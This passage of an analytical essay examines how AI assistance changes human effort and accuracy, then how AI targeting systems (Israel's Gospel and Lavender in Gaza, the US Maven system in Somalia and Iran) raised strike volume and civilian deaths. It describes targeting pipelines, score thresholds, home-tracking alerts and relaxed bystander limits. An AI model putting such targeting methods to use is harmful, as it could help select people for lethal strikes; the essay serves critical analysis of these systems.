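Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had been performing "well" and made "some". This difference in wording could explain the effect as well as the difference in accuracy could, and Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Recruiters with good AI did slightly better than those with none, though chance could again explain the difference. Ethan Mollick's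 book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, wrongly reports that they did worse.

### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves

A much larger experiment measured reduced effort more directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 and another 2,000 that September to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a probability of truth from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. They could also search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers measured effort by the seconds spent on each statement, whether the participant clicked a link to a Google search, and whether they reported using an outside source.

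People checked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated fifty-fifty. This may be partly because the AI is more confident about easy statements, which people would finish quickly anyway. The September participants therefore judged some statements without seeing the AI's rating. Seeing the rating cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements with a Google click from 42% to 37%. It saved about seven seconds when the AI gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true, but only one second when the AI was unsure.

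Accuracy rose from 68.9% without the AI's rating to 72.3% with it, even though people put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, across all statements, the drop in effort barely reduced how often people's own evidence pointed to the right answer. The reduction was larger, at 2.7 percentage points, on the fairly rare statements that the AI rated very likely false.

Participants lost more by overrating themselves. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, so someone who always copied it would have done slightly better than the September participants. In the July group, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and others judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight.

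Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide alone when it puts the chance that a statement is true below 33% or above 69%, and having people decide the rest after seeing the AI's rating. This arrangement got 74.9% of statements right. Hiding the rating from those people lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases well.

They then estimated what a better AI would change, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026. With web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time, 13.1 points better than GPT-4o. If people saw its ratings and still made every decision, their accuracy would rise by 8.9 points, from 74.1% to 83.0%, so about a third of the AI's improvement would not carry over to their decisions. Under the recommended division, people would judge 14% of statements, down from 45%, and would raise accuracy by only 0.3 or 0.4 points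 over Sol alone.

These figures depend on the assumption that people respond to a rating of, say, 95% in the same way whichever system produced it. That leaves out risk compensation, since people might start taking more risks after a month of rarely seeing Sol fail. Nobody in the experiment worked with one system long enough to show whether they would.

### When better AI lowers output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, worked out mathematically when more AI assistance would reduce what people produce. In their basic model, it never does. Output depends on the sum of the worker's effort and a joint contribution from skill and AI. Effort is a burden, so the worker stops once the burden of another unit would outweigh what it adds.

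Suppose that point is 10 units. If skill and AI contribute 4, the worker's effort adds 6. If a better AI raises the contribution to 7, effort adds only 3, so output stays at 10 and the whole improvement goes to reducing effort. Once skill and AI supply more than 10 units by themselves, effort is zero and output rises with every further improvement.

A paradox can appear when the AI sometimes fails and the worker must choose how hard to work before knowing whether it has. In a made-up example, output is 10x − x²/2, where x is total input, and reaches its maximum at x = 10. Each unit of effort reduces the worker's payoff by 2. Skill contributes nothing, and the AI contributes only when it works, which is 80% of the time.

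| AI's contribution when it works | Worker's chosen effort | Output when the AI works | Output when it fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 4 | 49.5 | 32 | 46 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The bottom row has the strongest AI, but average output is a sixth lower than with no AI. Near the maximum, extra input adds little output, so the AI's successes add almost nothing, while its failures lower output because the worker has stopped trying. Aouad and colleagues show that output can fall this way only if the returns on input diminish at an accelerating rate, as they do here. The fall disappears if the AI never fails, and it should shrink if workers can tell in advance which cases the AI is likely to get wrong, as the fact-checkers partly could from its ratings.

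The other paradox takes longer to appear because it works through skill. In this version, workers gain skill through effort and lose it at a steady rate. Better AI reduces effort, which leaves fewer people highly skilled. Output can then fall if skills fade quickly and an increase in AI assistance reduces skill development proportionally more than it raises the extra output of the more skilled. Even then, output rises before it falls as AI improves.

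This paradox disappears for basic skills that people rarely lose. It also disappears when the AI is so weak that everyone still has to make an effort, or so strong that nobody does. In the first case output stays level as the AI improves, and in the second it rises.

Some evidence fits the skill mechanism. Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding. Doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI may lose skill in a similar way. But the paradoxes are deduced from the model, which covers producing work such as text or code rather than making yes-or-no decisions about cases. On decisions, Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies. It found that adding AI to human work often failed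 to improve performance, and that the losses were larger in decisions than in creative tasks.

### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) that soldiers did not rubber-stamp the targets an AI system recommended, contrary to what many legal scholars expect. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*.

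Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias and that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract makes the more cautious claim that explanations reduced participants' aversion to the system.

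Future American officers also seem less likely to trust AI blindly than many people fear. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than did the trust of 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes.

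The Israeli result is serious evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. It tells us less about what happens when a system improves, because the experiment compared an AI source with a human one, not a worse AI with a better one. Soldiers who are suspicious at first may come to trust the system after months of good recommendations. An officer in a real campaign also has a queue of targets and a commander who wants them hit, and an experiment can't easily reproduce either.

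If added explanations make people more likely to approve an AI's recommendations, the explanations help when the recommendations are right and do harm when they are wrong.

### What a fixed caseload leaves out

The recruiters and fact-checkers could not use the time they saved to take on more cases, but an employer could. In the fact-checking task, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement under the recommended division, counting statements the AI decided alone as zero, compared with 44.6 seconds when they judged every statement with its help. The same staff could therefore process more than twice as many statements. The share of wrong answers fell much less, from 27.7% to 25.1%, so if volume grew by more than about 10%, there would be more wrong answers than before.

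The recruiters' times are consistent with this. Working without a break, a recruiter with the 75% system would review about 119 résumés an hour and make 29 wrong decisions. A recruiter with the 85% system would review about 191 and make 49 wrong decisions, almost the same error share. Right decisions would rise from 90 to 142.

Greater volume can also outweigh algorithm aversion. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 targets proposed by human analysts, but only 60% of those proposed by a system they distrust. If the system proposes 300 targets, they approve 180. Shereshevsky considers this the more profound risk but stresses that the argument is theoretical. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. A system that supplies far more targets removes that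 limit, even if every target is lawful and every officer is sceptical. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such a system, or would strike as widely as its human analysts allowed.

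## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Shereshevsky's worry about systems that supply more targets than people could find comes from the war in Gaza. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded by bombing Gaza much more heavily than in earlier campaigns, and used two decision-support systems to help find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects, while Lavender deals with people.

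Outsiders know about these systems partly from the army's statements and partly from intelligence officers, who spoke to journalists anonymously because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The two accounts conflict on the most important points. The British defence institute RUSI points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the officers' claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

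### From data to strike

Israel's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, developed the Gospel, and the army first used it in an operation in 2021. In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from many sources and suggests objects with a possible military use for an analyst to investigate. According to the Washington Post, which spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One learned to recognise the fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Analysts vet the suggestions, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of precise locations.

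The early version of the Gospel had a weakness that would tend to produce false positives. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, cites an American group that studied the 2021 operation and found that the army had not kept data on the possible targets its analysts rejected. The Gospel therefore had many examples of targets to learn from, but few of things that merely looked like targets. It is not publicly known whether the army has since corrected this.

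The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers. They said Lavender learns the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for them in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might count against someone, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers choose a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

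Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Three of the sources said the army used only unguided bombs against suspected junior militants, to save the more expensive ones. The unguided bombs often destroyed the whole building.

### What the officers said about checking

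In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Before approving such a strike, officers had to confirm the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. They could do this because only a few dozen men were on the target list. After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it turned to Lavender.

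About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged about 90% of the selections to be correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the only remaining check was that the person was a man, since the military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". He said officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped once they saw the system was usually right.

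This resembles risk compensation, because Lavender's measured accuracy of 90% became the reason to check less. Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, though, the officers did not each decide for themselves to check less. They said they had to treat Lavender's choice almost as an order.

B. also said that superiors kept demanding more targets, so when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At lower thresholds, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained it said its training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them made civilians with similar communication patterns more likely to score highly.

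The army also relaxed its limits on how many bystanders it could knowingly kill. Two sources said it had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants, but in the first weeks of the war it allowed up to 15 or 20 per militant. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again.

The Washington Post's sources also described weaker checks, although the checks they described took longer. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry in the target bank, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Two people said the army initially required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. But one soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming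 Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at times the only required check was that the target was male. This supports B.'s account, although the sources are anonymous and the two publications may have spoken to the same people.

The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If half were on duty at any moment and did nothing else, they could check the list's 37,000 names in under an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. At three minutes each they would need about 12 hours, and at five hours each, 51 days. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* predicted that commanders would want several people to cross-check each target, which would offset some of the efficiency gain, but if the officers' accounts are right, the army cut the checks to keep the speed.

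### The army's reply

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of people soldiers could attack. It later said that an analyst must independently examine each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, the commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm from that strike, so the rules forbid blanket allowances. The IDF also says the tools reduce errors.

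Much of this describes the rules, whereas the anonymous officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if units broke the rules, or if commanders relaxed them in the first weeks. But the army also told the Guardian that it does not use AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to believe, because in 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", said publicly that AI had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile units in 2021, as Israel Defense reported in *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of his lecture, in which he said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people take the final decisions.

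### Fifty targets a year, a hundred a day

The best-known figure for the increase in volume comes from Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as the army's chief of staff when he spoke to Ynet in 2023. In *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said its new targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 11-day war of May 2021, and the army attacked half of them. By these figures, the army produced targets at 730 times the old rate during the war.

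The comparison exaggerates what the software did. It sets a yearly total, presumably for mostly peaceful years, against the daily rate in a war, when rocket launchers and fighters come into the open. The new centre also employed hundreds of people. Other figures for the 2021 war are lower. If the centre had produced 100 targets a day for 11 days and the army had attacked half of them, it would have hit 550. But according to the Washington Post, an officer from Unit 8200 said 450 were hit with the help of data science, and press reports that Brumfiel cites attribute only about 200 to the Gospel.

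Kochavi had made a much smaller claim in November 2022. According to the JNS article *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he said the army could identify in "a month or two" as many targets as it used to find in a year. That is six to 12 times the earlier rate, and it covered several fronts, not only Gaza. Tal Mimran, a legal scholar who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, gave Brumfiel an estimate in between. He said a team of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days.

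The number of targets the army actually struck each day rose much less, from about 136 in the 2021 war (1,500 in total) to about 324 between 7 October and mid-December 2023 (more than 22,000 in total). The army had already used the Gospel in the 2021 war, so these figures don't cleanly compare war with and without the software.

For each of these figures, the table shows how far the error rate would have to fall to keep the number of wrong targets constant. The 10% error rate before the increase is an assumption, because no figure is available for the old process.

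| Comparison | Growth in volume | Error share needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets produced, Kochavi in 2023 | 730 times | 0.014% |
| Targets produced, Mimran's estimate | 50 to 120 times | 0.2% to 0.08% |
| Total targets struck, 2021 war and late 2023 | 15 times | 0.7% |
| Targets produced, Kochavi in 2022 | 6 to 12 times | 1.7% to 0.8% |
| Targets struck per day, 2021 war and late 2023 | 2.4 times | 4.2% |

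The top row would require no more than one mistake in 7,300 targets. Even if all 50 of the old targets had been mistakes, the new process would have to get no more than one in 730 wrong.

The evidence here suggests that the Gospel mainly made the army faster, and nobody has shown that the share of errors fell. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* reports that when the army announced its use of the system in November 2023, it said it wanted the machine's recommendations to match human identifications completely. A system that achieved this would make the same mistakes as the army's analysts, but faster. It could still leave them more time to catch those mistakes, but officers say they had less time. The Post also reports that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer.

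### What a 10% error share leaves out

If 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so a system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still wrongly mark thousands.

The army did not strike everyone on the list, and no public figure shows how many it did strike, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The 10% is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

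The error share was probably higher when the list was longest. B. said that the length of the list depended on the threshold and peaked at 37,000. If officers reached that peak by lowering the threshold after the sample check, the people they added had lower scores and were less likely to be militants. The magazine also describes the check both as a test of affiliation with Hamas and as a test of membership in its military wing. A police officer, for example, might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

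Some errors arise after the system has identified someone. B. said a common one occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. In other cases, the target had left before the bomb fell. Checking whether Lavender had correctly named a militant would miss both problems.

Above all, the 10% figure leaves out bystanders, who can far outnumber the people marked by mistake. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each with one target and ten bystanders, everyone inside dies, and ten of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. If better accuracy replaced the ten mistaken targets with real militants, 1,000 civilians would still die. If the army instead cancelled those ten strikes, 900 would die.

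Ten bystanders is probably more than the average. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. That is between four and five deaths per family. Even so, the choice to strike people at home and the number of bystanders the army accepts affect civilian deaths much more than a few percentage points of accuracy do.

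### Software, rules or orders

The increase in strikes coincided with new rules, a new war aim and strong pressure from superiors, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules". The sequence of events partly supports him, since the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing before it gave Lavender its larger role.

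Political leaders were also demanding more strikes. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, summarises +972's reporting on a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had.

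If those figures are right, the army hit about 750 targets a day before it gave Lavender its larger role. That was faster than its average over the first five weeks, which was roughly 430 a day based on the total of 15,000 in JNS's *IDF has struck 15,000-plus terror targets in first month of war*. The army could evidently bomb quickly as long as it had targets it had already identified, though software may have helped to find some of them.

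Earlier wars also suggest that software alone did not determine the pace. Anadolu reports that the 15,000 is about twice the number of attacks in the 51-day war of 2014, which implies roughly 150 a day then. In 2021, the army had the Gospel but followed the older rules, and it struck about 136 a day. The large increase came only after 7 October 2023, when the rules and aims also changed. The comparison is rough because the wars differed in other ways, and the 2021 war, at 11 days, may have been too short to use up the target bank.

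The speed of target production matters more in a longer war. Two people told the Washington Post that the target bank ran low after the initial bombardment and that the Gospel refilled it, allowing the campaign to continue without a break. According to *Seek and destroy*, a Ynet report from November 2023, the targeting centre was then producing about 150 targets a day. At that rate, it would have produced about 4,000 in the first 27 days of the war, a third of the 12,000 that the army said it had struck. The rest presumably came from the existing bank and other sources.

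The supply of targets also encouraged officers to keep striking. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative one day because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said that when the army called off a strike, staff moved on to the next target, since "you have another 36,000 waiting". The law of stretched systems predicts this use of spare capacity.

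Eventually the army faced other limits. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources mentioned American pressure and the large number of homes already in ruins. E.'s dates are hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists only two weeks into the war, so it is unclear from the testimony how long the practice lasted.

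Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the software produced targets quickly and also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, an army without the software could still have flattened buildings, but it would have had more trouble presenting the bombing as attacks on particular military targets.

Most plausibly, leaders and rules determined how much the army wanted to bomb, while the software helped it keep finding targets after the first days. It is unclear whether Gaza would have suffered much less destruction without the software. Analysts working by hand might have run out of targets, and commanders might have accepted the delay. But Netanyahu's reported answer to Halevi suggests that commanders might instead have bombed with less regard for what each building contained. One officer considered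 striking Lavender's junior targets more ethical than destroying evacuated high-rises purely as a deterrent, as the army had done. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### When every target is lawful

The argument about lawful targets, which Shereshevsky developed with fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany, applies even when the software makes no mistakes. Armies have usually stayed well within what the law permits, not only because they lacked the capacity to do more but also for moral and practical reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky call this the principle of restraint.

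In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, about 180 times the rate. With that many targets, an army that wants to strike as much as possible can come much closer to the legal limit. The effect is greatest where hatred between the two sides has already weakened moral and practical restraint. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett make the related argument in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI widens the range of people and objects that armies regard as legitimate targets, and that the result is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

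Supporters of the technology think faster targeting can save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that a war will be shorter and have fewer casualties if Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities faster. This is possible, particularly against an army with a limited stock of rocket launchers. But the war in Gaza had already lasted 14 months when the Post published his argument, and health authorities there had counted 45,000 deaths.

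The restraint argument also holds only if a lack of capacity to produce targets actually limited the bombing. In Gaza, the shrinking target bank and the shouted demands for more targets suggest that it did. The heavy bombing of the first two days suggests that a large stock of existing targets can delay that limit.

Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including a stricter rule of proportionality. The present rule prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but leaves commanders much discretion. One stricter version would presume that a strike assisted by a decision-support system is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target is of high value.

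Armies have followed similar limits voluntarily. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American campaign against Islamic State, said the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, according to +972 Magazine. B.'s testimony suggests that a low limit can reduce strikes even during a bombing campaign. He said that when the limit fell to five, attacking became "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

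Shereshevsky admits that "high-value target" would be hard to define. A strict limit could also encourage the defending side to place more fighters and weapons among civilians, since each civilian nearby would make an attack less likely to be lawful. Shereshevsky says the approach would succeed only if it did not create this incentive.

A fixed limit on expected deaths can also become an allowance. Officers said the limit of 15 or 20 sped up their work because they no longer had to weigh each target's value against the expected deaths. The limit's effectiveness also depends on how accurately the military estimates who is inside. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting mobile phones, then approved strikes on buildings if occupancy was 25% or less. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

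A limit per strike would also not restrict the number of strikes. An army that carried out ten times as many strikes, each just within a limit of five civilian deaths, could kill ten times as many civilians without breaking the proposed rule. In aviation, the limit applies to the total risk, so the risk permitted from each passing aircraft falls as traffic grows.

Establishing which strikes the rule covers would not be easy either. The army already says that Lavender is only a database. According to the Post, the people who wrote reports for senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that they always knew.

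## The US Maven system, from Somalia to Iran

The United States also seldom discloses which of its strikes relied on an algorithm, but its main targeting software has a longer public history than Israel's. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. By 2026, an officer could use it to choose a target, pick a weapon and order the strike. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's hundreds of interviews for her book *Project Maven* (2026). In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality but adds that readers may wonder whether Manson's sources gave a curated view.

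### From drone video to a targeting platform

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military had more cameras than people to watch the footage, and some of it went unwatched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the scale of the problem with a 2022 estimate from the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

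Maven's first task was to do some of this watching. Its contractors trained image-recognition models on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery. When a model detects something that looks like a vehicle or a person, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label.

Google helped with the early work but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which puts radar, satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. A user can select a detected target and see a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the distance, time and fuel for each. The user then orders the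 strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Analysts can also question the data in ordinary English through a language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude.

Image recognition is the only part of Maven that can become more or less accurate at spotting a truck. The platform around it mainly saves time, so it can increase the number of strikes even if detection accuracy never improves.

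### How often the detections are right

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) cites Manson's finding that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. In the early deployments that Kraus describes, more than half of the detections were wrong.

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS says the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy figure. The 60% figure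 is therefore at least two years old, and the field changes quickly.

A single percentage also combines false positives with misses, and it omits the confidence threshold above which the model draws a box around an object. But if the figures are roughly right, the military adopted Maven because it could process images that no analyst would have seen, not because it interpreted an image better than an analyst could.

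Suppose a day's footage contains 1,000 enemy vehicles, and analysts have time to watch a tenth of it. If they spot 84% of the vehicles in that tenth, they find 84. A system that detects 60% but processes all the footage finds 600. It also produces false alarms across ten times as much footage, which people have to sort out. So Maven increased volume from the beginning, at a lower accuracy per picture.

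A system can also detect an object correctly when that object is not a valid target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the passengers were farm workers on their way home. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If his account is true, an accuracy test would still score the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle.

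### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the Pentagon installed Maven at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

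Shabibi's article, a joint project of The Intercept and the British monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years on either side of that date. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and its death counts are minimums.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
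| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Rule for striking | near certainty that the target was present and civilians would be unharmed | looser |
| Time spent checking each strike | not known | not known |

Deaths rose by 54. If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, the 89 extra strikes would have added about 35 deaths. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike. This split is partly arbitrary, because about 11 of those 19 deaths result from the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rising together. Counting those 11 under volume would attribute 46 deaths to extra strikes and eight to the higher rate. Either way, most of the increase came from striking more often.

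The rise in deaths per strike is also less certain than the rise in strikes. The comparison rests on about nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, and about 32 of the later ones, or a little over one in five. If the true risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in four. Chance cannot plausibly explain why the number of strikes more than doubled. To keep deaths at 25 with 153 strikes, the military would have had to cut deaths per strike by 58%.

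Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rule that commanders must be nearly certain of not harming civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks and allegations of civilian casualties spiked in Yemen as well as Somalia after Trump loosened the targeting rules in his first term. That suggests looser rules could produce such a rise even if software contributed little.

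Maven may also have done very little in its first months. Kraus says that the special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown number of strikes in which operators switched Maven off or ignored it. Because more than half of its detections were wrong, there may have been no accuracy gain to use for either safety margins or greater volume.

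The Somali figures count against advocates' claim that AI makes targeting more precise and spares civilians, and Shabibi finds no sign of such a benefit there. But the comparison is too weak to rule one out. Under the looser rules, the same number of strikes might have killed more people without Maven. Shabibi also calls it "nigh impossible" to isolate AI's effect when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

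The result also depends on who counts the casualties. The Intercept (2020) reports that Africa Command, which oversees American operations in Somalia, admitted to only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

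Nobody could repeat Shabibi's comparison today from official figures, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*). The command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, compared with an average of about 77 a year in the two years after Maven arrived.

### A tenfold rise in targets

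In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Multiplied, those gains would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000.

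These figures measure how fast people can work with the system, and none comes with an error rate. The first day of a planned war is also an easy test, because planners can prepare targets months or years ahead. Maven's use in Ukraine gives a better idea of what it can find in the middle of a war. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to locate Russian targets, which the corps passed to the Ukrainians. The corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest.

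It is also unclear how many of the first 1,000 targets in Iran were found by Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude, working inside the Smart System, suggested about 1,000. Stanley, quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, described a more limited role. He said Maven combined data into a shared picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to do it. That would have sped up attacks on targets already on a list.

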